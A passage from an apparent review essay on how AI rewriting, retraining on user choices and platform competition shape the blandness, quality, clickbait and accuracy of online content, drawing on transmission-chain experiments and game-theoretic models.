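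The chains also muted emotion. In a set of posts about leaving a job and moving to another city, the most excited one, written partly in capitals, fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point intensity scale. Ghafouri and Ferrara then wrote five posts, each expressing a different emotion, and had a model judge which emotion was dominant at each stage.

| Original emotion | Still dominant after 100 steps | Still dominant in the version for humans |
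|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anger and anxiety persisted through a hundred rewrites for other AI agents, but a single rewrite for a person often removed them, mostly replacing them with hope. AI producers write for people, so the last column is more relevant.

The texts also presented less disagreement. Those that set out three perspectives on data privacy kept fewer than one on average, and the share that described the choice as involving trade-offs fell from 100% to 59%. When a text contained four arguments about a political issue, the two that people tend to find persuasive kept 25% of their content and the two weaker ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against the policy survived about equally well, so the model did not clearly favor either side, but readers had fewer reasons to consider.

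### Easier to believe and harder to learn from

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people for each kind of text and showed them either the originals or the versions for human readers. People who read the original library story answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, while those who read the rewritten one answered 42% correctly. Only 1% of the people who read the rewritten story could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan.

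By contrast, the credibility rating of the hedged sweetener text rose from 3.78 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale, and that of the assertive one rose from 3.42 to 4.31. Readers were also more willing to share both. Bland content can therefore be popular without being accurate, at least if accuracy includes conveying how well a claim is supported and who disputes it.

However, the gain in credibility and the loss of facts appeared in different texts. Readers of the shortened library story noticed that it told them less, and Ghafouri and Ferrara report no credibility ratings for it. The sweetener originals were also deliberately extreme, so almost any moderate rewrite would have sounded more sensible. Comparing the rewrite with a carefully edited human text would have been a harder test.

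Personal posts fared worse. Readers said they were less likely to "like" the rewritten posts about changing jobs, and found them less genuine. The effect of blandness on engagement may depend on the type of content, since people want a news summary to sound measured but expect a friend's post to show some feeling.

### Attractors in earlier models

The first well-known experiment of this kind suggested almost the opposite. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT stories that psychologists had already tested on people. They asked it to summarise each story and then to summarise the summary, usually for three steps, and repeated every chain five times.

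In its summaries, ChatGPT kept much the same details as people do. When it summarised a story about a girl flying to Australia, it kept bad events, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, more often than good ones, such as a move to business class. The girl also saw a man take an old woman's bag, either to help her or to steal it, and the summaries mostly presented this as theft. ChatGPT also favoured gossip, details that fit gender stereotypes, and warnings, such as that a running shoe could cause sprained ankles. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggested that the model had picked up these content biases from its training data, which consist of what people chose to write down and repeat. If so, AI rewriting should make content more alarming.

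Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked at more models and longer chains. Six models rephrased, continued or took inspiration from 20 texts by humans for 50 steps, five times each. Perez and colleagues measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. They then fitted a straight line relating the value of a property at the end of a chain, $z_{50}$, to its value in the original text, $z_0$:

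$$z_{50} = \alpha + \beta z_0$$

If the final text starts another chain of 50 steps, the same line predicts where that chain will end, and so on. When $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1, the values approach a fixed point,

$$z^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

This is the position of the attractor, and Perez and colleagues define its strength as $1-|\beta|$. If $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a text that starts at 10 moves to 4, then 2.8, then 2.56, and approaches 2.5. A text that starts at 0 approaches the same value from below. With a strength of 1, a single chain would take every text to the attractor, and with a strength of 0 there would be no pull. Ghafouri and Ferrara's certainty scores fit this description well. The gap between the five bolder and the five more hedged texts shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which gives a slope of about 0.08 and a strength of about 0.92.

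Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. The attractors for toxicity were the strongest, and toxicity fell close to zero within a few steps. Attractors were also stronger when the model had more freedom, and "continue this text" changed texts more than "rephrase this text". An operator who asks for a new post inspired by an old one should therefore expect more drift than one who asks for a paraphrase.

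The attractors differed between models, though. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to make texts shorter, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B tended to make them longer. Positivity converged on one value in most models but on two in the Llama models. Producers who use the same model may come to produce similar content, but a market with several popular models could end up with several styles.

### Why the 2023 result pointed the other way

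The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which details of a story survived, while Ghafouri and Ferrara rated the tone of the whole text. A summary can keep a negative detail, such as a nasty cold, drop a positive one, such as a business-class seat, and still sound calm. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* used 1,068 human raters to assess whole retellings and found that emotions stayed stable. The paper suggests that ChatGPT may keep specific negative details while adding new material that balances them.

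The 2026 results also partly agree with those from 2023. Anger and anxiety lasted longer than hope when the model wrote for another AI agent, and dropped sharply only when it wrote for a person. The 2023 prompt was a request for a shorter story, with no mention of a reader. The number of steps probably matters less, because most of the change in the 2023 chains happened in the first summary.

Training is another likely cause. Acerbi and Stubbersfield warned that their findings might not hold for later models, which companies had trained more heavily to avoid harmful output. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning strengthened the pull toward low toxicity but barely moved the attractor's position. Human feedback can't be the whole explanation, though, since OpenAI had already used it to train the first ChatGPT. Giving the 2023 stories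 to a 2026 model and scoring the results both ways would show how much each cause contributes.

Terminology adds to the confusion, because *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, classes content biases as a form of cultural selection. That label fits the details within a summary, which compete for space. But each step of these chains produces only one text, which the next model rewrites whether it is good or bad, so at the level of whole posts the chains show only transformation.

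### Retraining on what users choose

Selection can also make content uniform if companies train new models on the outputs that users pick. Ferbach and colleagues showed that the best-liked outputs eventually take over, which eliminates one kind of variety.

A model with output distribution $p_t$ produces $K$ outputs, independently of one another. The user picks output $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

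where $r$ is the reward. Let $w$ stand for $e^{r}$, and consider one particular output $x$. It may come up in any of the $K$ positions, all equally likely, so it has $K$ ways to appear and win. Multiplying its chance of being picked by $K$ turns the sum under the fraction line into an average. If the next model learns the chosen outputs perfectly, the share of $x$ therefore changes by the factor

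$$\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{\text{average of } w \text{ over the } K \text{ outputs on offer}}\right]$$

E is an average over the $K-1$ rivals that happen to appear beside $x$. When $K$ is large, the denominator nearly equals the average over everything the model produces. Each round thus multiplies a variant's share by the exponential of its reward and divides it by a number shared by all variants. After $t$ rounds, the share of $x$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$.

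Small differences in reward therefore compound. Suppose a model starts by writing odd, plain and heart-warming stories in equal numbers, and these earn rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. After 10 rounds, the shares are 9%, 24% and 67%. After 30 rounds, 95% of the stories are heart-warming and about one in 400 is odd, even though readers liked the odd ones only slightly less than the others.

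The same rule shows why the average of $w$ rises. Its new value is the old average of $w^2$ divided by the old average of $w$, which gives

$$\mathrm{E}_{t+1}[w] = \mathrm{E}_t[w] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(w)}{\mathrm{E}_t[w]}$$

This is the selection term of the Price equation, with fitness itself as the trait. Since the average can't exceed the highest value available at the start, the gains must shrink to zero, and so must the variance. The process is slower when $K$ is small. For example, if users see only four pictures, no picture's share can more than quadruple in one round.

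In this model, variety in reward disappears, but two outputs that users like equally keep the same ratio forever. If people enjoyed a thousand kinds of story equally, all thousand would survive. Content becomes uniform only if few kinds share the top reward. A reward can also favour some kinds by accident. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on the pictures that a classifier recognised most confidently. This rule did not explicitly favour any subject, but the classifier was more confident about some subjects than others, and the ten categories of picture became steadily more unequal.

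Adding real data at every round limits the collapse. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of chosen outputs to real data in the training set. If a variant makes up a share $d$ of the real data and a share $c$ of the chosen outputs, its share in the next model is

$$\frac{d + \lambda c}{1+\lambda}$$

The real data alone keep every variant at or above $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its original share $d$. If half the training data are real, $\lambda$ is 1, so no variant can fall below half its original share. In the example with three kinds of story, the shares would settle at about 30%, 33% and 37%, instead of one kind taking over.

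There is also an upper limit. Choosing among $K$ outputs multiplies a share by at most $K$, so if $\lambda$ is less than $1/(K-1)$, no variant that starts at its real-data share can ever exceed

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda(K-1)}$$

times that share. With four outputs and one chosen output for every five real items, the limit is 2.5. The logarithm of this number is Ferbach and colleagues' bound on how far the whole distribution can drift. When they added real pictures to the image experiment, the ten categories stayed roughly equal while the average reward still rose a little.

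These guarantees hold only if the real data do not change. A company that collects its "real" text from the web will gather more and more AI output, and the guaranteed minimum for rare kinds of content will fall as their share of the web falls.

### Two models that learn from each other

Ferbach and colleagues studied a single model that trains on its own output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that each train on their own output and the other's. They proved that the pair settles at one stable point if both models receive enough real data in every round. The proof relies on assumptions that large neural networks don't strictly satisfy, but the image generators in their experiments also settled.

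When there are several models, training them on what users choose does not necessarily please those users. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a formula that rewarded one model for warm colours and a second for cool ones. They then added more selected images to the first model's training data. This made its pictures warmer, as intended, when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the second model, but lowered its score when the share was much higher. When the two models depended heavily on each other, neither produced pictures that scored well by its own standard.

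Two groups with strong and opposite tastes can end up with content that suits neither when models are trained on a mix of outputs that different people chose for different reasons. Companies create such a mix when they scrape training data from the whole web. The resulting content may look bland even if no model is biased toward bland content.

### Kitsch

In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that uniformity and popularity have the same origin. They use the philosopher Tomas Kulka's criteria for kitsch. Kitsch depicts things that reliably move people, such as childhood or lost love, in a competent but conventional style that lets everyone recognise the subject at once. It adds nothing to what people already felt about the subject.

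On their account, each stage of training pushes models toward bland and uniform content. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which rewards common phrases and themes. Developers then train it on human ratings, which reward what most raters like immediately. Klinge and colleagues add that a model has no experience of its own to communicate, so it can only arrange familiar material skilfully.

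They tested the idea with ten very short stories that had won competition prizes. GPT-4o reduced each story to a one-sentence premise, then wrote a new story of the same length from the premise alone. In one of the originals, a father sits drinking on a park bench with nobody to go home to. In GPT-4o's version, he clutches his dead daughter's stuffed lion and finally feels "a flicker of resolve". Gemini gave anxious posts the same turn from despair to hope when it wrote for people.

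In the main study, 101 readers chose one of four definitions of kitsch and compared the stories without knowing who had written them. Readers who defined kitsch as emotionally charged content judged the AI story kitschier in 85.1% of their ratings. For those who defined it as text that is easy to take in, the figure was 70.6%. Readers who thought "kitsch" simply meant bad art mostly applied it to the human stories. Whatever their definition, readers tended to enjoy the AI stories more, preferring them in 67% of ratings overall.

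The experiment's premises were already rather kitschy, which weakens its findings. One premise includes the phrase "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss" about a parent, and a human writer who started from it might also have produced something sentimental. Klinge and colleagues didn't compare GPT-4o with a version that had no training on human ratings, so they can't tell which stage of training is responsible. The claim that predicting words makes conventional style almost inevitable also seems too strong, because which words are likely to come next depends on the prompt, and a strange prompt makes strange text likely.

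Both studies found that models replace something particular with something familiar. In a news summary, the familiar thing is a neutral tone, and in a short story it is a tear followed by a little hope. "Bland" is a slightly misleading name for this shared finding, because kitsch is sentimental, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains removed emotion from excited posts.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which stories passed along a chain: one contributor planned a story, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Human judges rated the stories from all-AI chains as more creative than those from all-human chains, but the AI stories written for the same prompt resembled one another more. People often cut or transformed what they received, while AI agents tended to keep it and elaborate on it.

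Putting one person into an otherwise automatic chain restored some of the variety. When the person planned the story, the collection became more diverse without a drop in creativity ratings, and the later AI stages did not undo the gain in diversity. When the person made the revisions, the collection also became more diverse, but judges rated the stories less creative. An operator who wants varied content may therefore need people only at the planning stage. But no single reader sees the whole collection, so operators competing for engagement have little reason to pay for that variety.

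### What an audience would change

The main objection to the evidence from chains is that chains have no audience. Each text goes on to the next model however dull it is. On a platform, an angry post might get ten times as many shares and imitators as a calm one, and this selection could restore whatever the models remove.

As in the worked example, a trait with an engagement advantage of $s$ dies out if models remove it from more than $s/(1+s)$ of its copies. Ghafouri and Ferrara's figures allow a rough estimate of the removal rate for anger. Over 100 rewrites for other AI agents, the share of angry texts fell from 100% to 94%, a loss of about 0.06% per rewrite, so an engagement advantage of 0.1% would be enough to preserve anger. A single rewrite for a human reader reduced the share from 94% to 59%, a loss of 37%. If that loss occurred in every round, an angry post would have to leave at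 least 59% more copies than a calm one for anger to persist. An anxious post would need to leave more than three and a half times as many copies as a calm one.

These numbers are based on the assumptions that every rewrite removes as much as the one that Ghafouri and Ferrara measured, and that models never make a calm post angry. A fresh post may also be harder to make cheerful than one that has already been rewritten a hundred times. Even so, the chains are relevant despite having no audience, because an engagement advantage of 5 or 10% will not preserve a trait that models remove from a third of all copies.

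An audience would not always oppose the models' tendencies, either. Readers preferred GPT-4o's stories and were more willing to share the smoothed-out texts about sweeteners. Sometimes the audience is itself a model, for example when an AI assistant picks products for its user. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *AI–AI bias* that language models chose items whose descriptions were written by a language model more often than humans did. In such cases, selection and rewriting both push content toward the style that models already produce.

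But operators can change how often models tone things down. They can ask for an angry post, or train the model on successful posts, as in *Moloch's Bargain*. Suppose that 1% of posts start out angry and come from a prompt that keeps 99% of angry posts angry in each round, and that anger brings a 5% advantage. All other producers use default prompts and publish calm posts. If successful prompts get copied along with the posts, the angry posts grow by a factor of $1.05 \times 0.99$, or about 1.04, in each round relative to the calm ones. They would be as common as the calm posts after about 119 rounds. Models' default tendencies can therefore keep content bland for a long time, but only while few operators have a reason to override them, or while the operators who override them gain too little for others to notice and copy.

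## The view that quality and attention tricks rise together

According to the third view, operators who override a model's default style choose what to ask for instead strategically. They compare the resources that quality and attention tricks each require with the audience each wins, given the platform's ranking metric and what rivals are likely to publish. The view predicts that content becomes both better made and more manipulative, because quality makes people willing to put up with tricks.

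### A game between creators

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this choice as a game. Two or more creators each publish one item and decide how much quality and how many gaming tricks to put into it. Users like quality and dislike tricks, such as clickbait titles or offensive language. Quality and tricks both raise the item's engagement score, but raising it with tricks takes less effort than raising it with quality does.

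A user then arrives at the platform. The platform excludes any item that would leave this user worse off than not using the platform, and recommends the one with the highest engagement score among the rest. The winning creator earns 1 and the others earn nothing, though all have already paid for production. Tricks therefore help a creator beat its rivals but may drive the user away. Quality helps a creator both beat its rivals and keep the user, but it costs more to produce than tricks do.

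In a linear version of the game, an item with quality $q$ and gaming $g$ gives the user a benefit of

$$u = q - \frac{g}{t} + a$$

Here $t$ is the user's tolerance for tricks and $a$ is the benefit of an item made with no effort. The user accepts the item if $u$ is at least 0, and the item's engagement score is $q + g$.

Suppose first that tricks cost nothing. A creator should then use as many as the user will tolerate, which is

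$$g = t(q + a)$$

With $t = 2$ and $a = 0.5$, the highest tolerable gaming level is 1 for an item of quality 0 and 3 for an item of quality 1. At those levels, their engagement scores are 1 and 4. One unit of quality therefore adds three units of engagement, two of which come from the extra tricks.

Immorlica and colleagues proved a general form of this result that applies when tricks cost something and all users are equally tolerant. In equilibrium, an item with more tricks than another has at least as much quality. If users differ in tolerance, the pattern holds among items aimed at the same kind of user, but not necessarily across the whole platform.

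The game also determines how much quality creators supply. No creator can settle on a fixed level, because a rival could win every time by doing slightly better. With two creators and tricks that cost nothing, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1, with all levels equally likely. An item of quality $q$ then beats its rival with probability $q$, so it earns $q$ on average, which equals its production cost. Every level therefore makes zero profit on average, so selection that copies the most profitable items favors no quality level at this mix.

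### What users get out of it

The user in this example sees the better of two items, which has an average quality of 2/3, but gains nothing from it because creators add tricks until the item is barely worth having. If the platform instead picked at random among acceptable items, creators would make no effort and the user would get the baseline benefit of 0.5. Immorlica and colleagues proved that when users are equally tolerant and the baseline is above zero, ranking by engagement always leaves them worse off than random recommendation.

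If tricks cost something, each creator spends part of its budget on them. At 0.1 per unit, a creator first spends up to 0.1 on tricks alone. After that, each unit of quality comes with two units of tricks, for a combined cost of 1.2. Since no creator will spend more than the prize of 1, quality never exceeds $0.9/1.2$, or 0.75. The following table gives averages for the items the user sees, with two creators and the same $t$ and $a$.

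| How the platform ranks items | Cost of one unit of gaming | Quality | Gaming | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.94 | 0.002 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.13 | 0.04 |
| At random | any | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| By quality alone | any | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |

Immorlica and colleagues proved that whenever users are equally tolerant, quality falls as tricks take more effort. They suggest that a platform could therefore improve quality by publishing its ranking metric, so that creators spend less effort working out how to game it. But in the table, the user's benefit rises slightly as quality falls, because gaming falls too, so making tricks easier would help only someone who cares about quality for its own sake.

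Generative AI makes passable content nearly free, which amounts to raising $a$. If $a$ rises from 0.5 to 1 and tricks are free, users will tolerate one more unit of tricks at every level of quality, and creators will add it. Similarly, if quality becomes cheaper to produce, content improves, but tricks increase to match and the user's benefit stays at zero. This is an extreme case because it assumes that all users have the same tolerance and that creators know it exactly.

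Real audiences vary, which can make matters worse or better. When users fall into $N$ groups with very different tolerances, each creator aims at one group. It can expect only a fraction of the audience, so it puts only a fraction as much into quality. Immorlica and colleagues constructed cases with free tricks in which the average quality that users consume is at most $1/N$, compared with 2/3 if the platform ranked by quality. Ranking by engagement can then even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. But they also found cases with two groups of fairly similar tolerance in which users are better off with engagement ranking than with random recommendation.

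### A weak test on Twitter

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and tricks in an existing survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one. They used the anger that readers perceived in a tweet, rated from 0 to 4, as a measure of gaming, and the number of favourites as a measure of quality.

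Angrier tweets had slightly more favourites. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.13 in personalised feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. Among political tweets it was 0.09 and 0.14 respectively, and among other tweets 0.05 and close to zero. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge the correlation is weak, and suggest that participants may have used the anger scale differently.

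The larger difficulty is that favourites are a form of engagement. If the first view is right and anger earns favourites, the same correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better than calm ones. It would also appear if accounts with many followers wrote angrier tweets. A better test would be to have people rate the quality of tweets without seeing who wrote them or how popular they were. The Twitter data are compatible with the third view but are hardly better evidence for it than for the first.

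### When producers specialise

The discussion so far assumes that everyone agrees on what quality is. In practice, one person wants recipes and another wants football, so producers must choose whom to please. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) examines when competing producers make different kinds of content and when they all make the same kind.

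In the model, each item is a vector with one number for each thing that users might care about. The vector's direction is the item's genre, and its length is the item's quality. The cost of making an item is its length raised to a power $\beta$. The platform shows each user the item that suits them best.

Consider two audiences of equal size with nothing in common. An item worth 1 to one audience and 0 to the other has length 1 and costs 1. An item worth 1 to both has length $\sqrt{2}$, so it costs $2^{\beta/2}$. If $\beta$ is 2, the second item costs twice as much and reaches twice as many people. Above 2, pleasing both audiences at once costs more than it is worth, so producers specialise. Below 2, they all make the same compromise. If the audiences' tastes lie at an angle $\theta$ to each other, the threshold becomes

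$$\beta^{*} = \frac{2}{1-\cos\theta}$$

The formula gives 2 for audiences with nothing in common and 4 for audiences whose tastes are 60 degrees apart, and the value grows without limit as their tastes converge. The number of producers does not appear in the formula, so adding many new accounts would not by itself make content more varied.

When producers all settle on one genre, they choose the one that maximizes the product of all users' values, which avoids leaving any user with almost nothing. Competition then drives their profits to zero, while specialised producers can remain profitable. Jagadeesan and colleagues also computed the shared genre for 943 people who had rated films, and it leaned toward whatever was cheapest to make. If a model can write warm, fluent prose for almost nothing but original reporting remains expensive, a shared genre of AI content would probably lean toward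 the prose.

AI producers probably have a reason to specialise. A post costs them almost nothing up to the limit of what their model can do, and spending more on it doesn't take them past that limit. This corresponds to a very large $\beta$ in the formula. An operator who can write a second version of a post for a cent has little reason to compromise between two audiences.

AI can also push human producers toward narrower content. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, modelled producers who divide limited space between information that everybody values and information that matters mainly to their own audience. Once AI summaries become reliable enough, they draw away the readers whose interests least match a producer's content. The producer then has less reason to appeal to everyone and caters to the readers who remain. The shift is smaller when more producers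 compete.

### Producers who use the same model

Producers who share a generative model may find it hard to differ even when they want to. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) assumes that a model ranks its possible outputs by likelihood, and that a user can make the choice among them more or less random but cannot change the ranking. Producers who publish the same kind of content reduce one another's earnings.

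In Raghavan's simplest example, two producers each choose between a popular kind of content worth 3 and a less popular kind worth 2, and split the value if they choose the same one. If the rival makes the popular kind with probability $p$, a producer earns $3(1 - p/2)$ on average from the popular kind and $1 + p$ from the less popular kind. These are equal at $p = 4/5$, so in equilibrium each producer makes the less popular kind a fifth of the time, whereas a producer without competition would never make it.

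This is still too little variety for the audience. If the value of each kind is counted once when at least one producer makes it, the average total in equilibrium is 3.6. If each producer made the less popular kind two-fifths of the time, the average would be 3.8, the most possible when both follow the same rule. Raghavan proved that more producers and heavier penalties for crowding both increase variety in equilibrium. Raghavan also proved that the equilibrium is never more varied than is best for society and always delivers at least half the best possible value.

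Competition can thus counteract the uniformity that the second view predicts, but only if producers are worse off when their content is similar. Raghavan does not consider markets in which producers gain from resembling one another. The incentive to differ may disappear on a platform that promotes posts similar to current hits.

Raghavan also had six small open models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. In most of the experiments, players who gave the same answer shared the points. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. With more players, Phi-3.5 overtook Llama because it had more correct alternatives, while many of Llama's new answers were wrong when it had to vary them. A benchmark that grades one answer at a time would therefore have ranked Llama higher, even though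 Phi-3.5 did better against more competitors.

The game also shows how a demand for novelty can reduce accuracy. As the number of players rose, making a model's choices more random became a better strategy, even though it produced more mistakes and invalid answers scored nothing. If readers can't recognise mistakes, being wrong is an even easier way for a producer to be original.

### A mix that does not match the audience

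*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) gives producers less control over the shared generator. Each creator can make one item by hand, at a cost, or take a random output from the generator for free. An item earns more when its kind is scarce relative to demand. The kinds are variations within one request, such as different pictures of a dog with a tennis ball, and steering the generator toward a particular one would take effort.

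Chaimanowong proved that the equilibrium mix of content cannot match the audience's tastes unless the generator's output already does, whatever bonus the platform pays to items whose revenue passes a threshold. If the mix did match, every item would earn the same, so all items or none would qualify for the bonus, and making something by hand would bring extra cost without extra income. All creators would then switch to the generator, whose output would pull the mix away from what people want. A bonus can still bring the mix very close to the audience's tastes. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) points to a risk that a different kind of payment could backfire.

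A large mismatch can reduce engagement only slightly. Suppose half the audience wants photographs and half wants cartoons, but the generator makes photographs 80% of the time. Suppose also that making a picture by hand costs as much as a picture would earn if supply matched demand, and call that amount 1. Under the earnings formula in Chaimanowong's worked examples, a cartoon earns about 1.58, or 0.58 after the cost of drawing it. A random output of the generator earns 0.95 on average and costs nothing, so nobody draws cartoons, and the half of the audience that wants them gets only a fifth of the content. Yet total engagement is only about 5% below its maximum, so a platform that watches engagement may hardly notice. Under these assumptions, people draw cartoons again only when cartoons make up less than about 14% of the generator's output.

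An earlier model gave a more optimistic result for human creators. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an AI system's strength on a topic grows with the amount people have written about it. When human output shrinks, the AI weakens too, and the paper finds that a stable mix of the two is possible. Chaimanowong's model holds the generator fixed within each round, so the generator does not weaken as people stop creating. The more optimistic result applies best to topics on which AI needs a constant supply of new human work, such as local news.

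Operators can also choose among several generators. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, studied platforms that each pick one model from a common pool, while users go to whichever platform serves them best. All platforms pick the same model if it is the best one for a large enough group of users. Two-thirds of all users is large enough if the model's lead within that group is as big as the largest gap between it and any rival among other users.

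Giving platforms more models to choose from does not always help users, because a new general-purpose model can replace two specialised ones even when users would be better off keeping both. In one constructed example, two platforms used different models and the average value to users was 0.85. When a third model that was fairly good for everyone became available, both platforms adopted it, and the average fell slightly, to 0.84.

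### Accuracy that readers cannot see

In all these games, producers compete on what users value when they decide what to consume. Immorlica and colleagues mention time-consuming fact-checking as an example of quality that takes effort to produce. Fact-checking counts as quality in their model only if users can tell that someone has done it.

If users can't tell whether content is accurate, a producer who stops checking facts saves money and keeps the same engagement score and audience. In equilibrium, no producer pays for checking, so content is only as accurate as the generator's unchecked output. An invented detail that no reader suspects may even count as quality, because $q$ measures only what users value on sight.

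Even when readers can see some of the improvement from checking, producers may spend nothing on it. Let $v$ be the rise in perceived quality from spending one unit on checking, where spending the same amount on better pictures or livelier prose raises it by 1. In the linear model, producers spend nothing on checking if $v$ is below 1. If readers notice only a tenth of the improvement, checking has to cost a tenth as much to compete with polish. With diminishing returns, producers would do some of both, but still less checking than readers would want if they could see the errors.

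AI reduces the work needed both to check content and to polish it, and only the ratio between the two matters to the producer. Accuracy can also rise without any effort from the producer, since better models make fewer mistakes without being asked. The third view therefore implies that competition does little to make content more accurate than the model's unaided output, however polished the content becomes. It does not imply that AI content becomes steadily less accurate.

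### How well AI producers fit the assumptions

For simplicity, Immorlica and colleagues assume that users know what an item is worth to them before they consume it. The limit on tricks in their model, $g = t(q+a)$, depends on this assumption. Clickbait headlines work because readers learn what an item is worth to them only after the platform has recorded their click. When users can't judge an item in advance, a producer can exceed the limit and lose nothing until disappointed readers learn to avoid that producer.

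Creators in the model also know users' tastes and the mix of tolerances in the audience, though not which user will see their content. AI producers know less. Even Meta's click predictor did only a little better than guessing. But an AI producer can publish dozens of versions and keep those that do well, so it may find the most profitable combination by trial and error even if nobody understands why it works.

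The game fits AI producers better than people in two respects. In equilibrium, each creator chooses at random from a range of items, which is a poor description of how a journalist works. A language model's randomness already gives an operator a range of posts, some better and some more sensational than others, though this range may not match the equilibrium distribution because the model's randomness does not adjust to competition. Many AI producers also use the same tools at similar prices, which fits the assumption that all creators face the same costs.

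The assumption of a single, simultaneous choice fits worst, because AI producers publish constantly and revise their prompts in response to results. Repeated adjustment need not lead to an equilibrium. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers who compete for citations in AI-generated answers. At each step, one publisher makes any change to its document that improves its position, after accounting for a penalty for straying from what it originally wanted to write.

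If the platform gives all the credit to the document closest to its answer, some versions of this game have no stable state in which every publisher sticks to one document, so publishers keep revising indefinitely. In simulations, publishers usually settled when the platform shared credit more smoothly. However, some stable rules left publishers and users considerably worse off in total than unstable ones did.

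Immorlica and colleagues' platform also gives everything to one winner, and their equilibrium exists only because creators randomise. If AI producers instead adjust step by step, quality and tricks might rise together for a while as each producer outdoes the others. Once winning costs more than the prize is worth, some producer would drop back to cheap content and the climb would start again. A study that sampled a platform at one moment could find content at any point in that cycle.

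## The view that audiences keep falsehood in check

In the fourth view, audiences have more judgement than in the other three. Readers may remember that an account misled them, find a claim implausible, or get nearly all their news from a few outlets they trust. A producer who invents details then gains less than the first view implies and risks losing its existing audience. The main advocates are Acerbi, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, and Sacha Altay and Felix Simon, who study news and misinformation. They argue that the supply of false content has long been plentiful, so demand limits its spread.

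### Why cheap supply might change little

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) responded to predictions that generative AI would flood the internet with falsehood. They argue that more supply raises consumption only if false content is scarce or if people want falsehoods they can't find. Neither seems to be true. Anyone can already invent a story or crop a photograph misleadingly with almost no effort, and many such posts go unnoticed. People who want misinformation are also easy to satisfy, because they care less about the details than the broad narrative. AI also doesn't give people more time to read. As evidence that demand matters, Simon, Altay and Mercier note that conspiracy theories are easy to find worldwide but are more popular in more corrupt countries.

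They make a similar argument about quality. A more convincing fake has little effect if most people stick to mainstream outlets and never see it, and AI can help those outlets improve too. They conclude that, because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation.

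That range matches the present ratio of reliable to unreliable content, which is 19:1 if 5% is unreliable and 99:1 if 1% is. This ratio compares total amounts at one moment, but selection depends on how many copies each post leaves. As in the earlier worked example, a small advantage in copies is enough for a rare kind of post to take over, so something else must keep false posts from outperforming true ones.

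Simon and Altay suggest in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that reputation keeps falsehood in check. News outlets and popular influencers reach people because people trust them, and competitors would gladly expose any deception. Simon and Altay write that getting caught using AI to mislead would be "a death sentence" for most news sources. The loss $L$ in the earlier inequality, $g > qL$, would then be close to 1, so a fabrication that gains 2% is a bad bet if the chance of discovery is above about 2%. This reasoning applies better to a newspaper than to an operator with fifty anonymous accounts, who can replace any account that readers stop trusting.

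Simon and Altay also looked back at the 2024 elections and found that traditional influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more than AI. Many commentators had expected AI to mislead voters on a large scale.

### How much false content people see

*Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) collects estimates of how much of people's online news comes from unreliable sources. The figures were 0.7 to 6% in the United States, 4 to 5% in France, about 1% in Germany and 0.1% in the United Kingdom. Misinformation made up 0.15% of everything Americans read and watch, including television. By contrast, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which Americans guessed that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

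Budak and colleagues report that a small group accounts for most of the exposure, so most people see even less than these averages suggest.

| Content | Group of users | Group's share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, around the 2016 US election | 1% | 80% |
| Tweets from Russian influence accounts | 1% | 70% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content in the US, 2016–2019 | Less than 1% | 85% |
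| Extremist YouTube channels, July–December 2020 | 6.3% | 79.8% |
| Untrustworthy news sites, 2016 US campaign | The 20% with the most conservative information diets | 62% |
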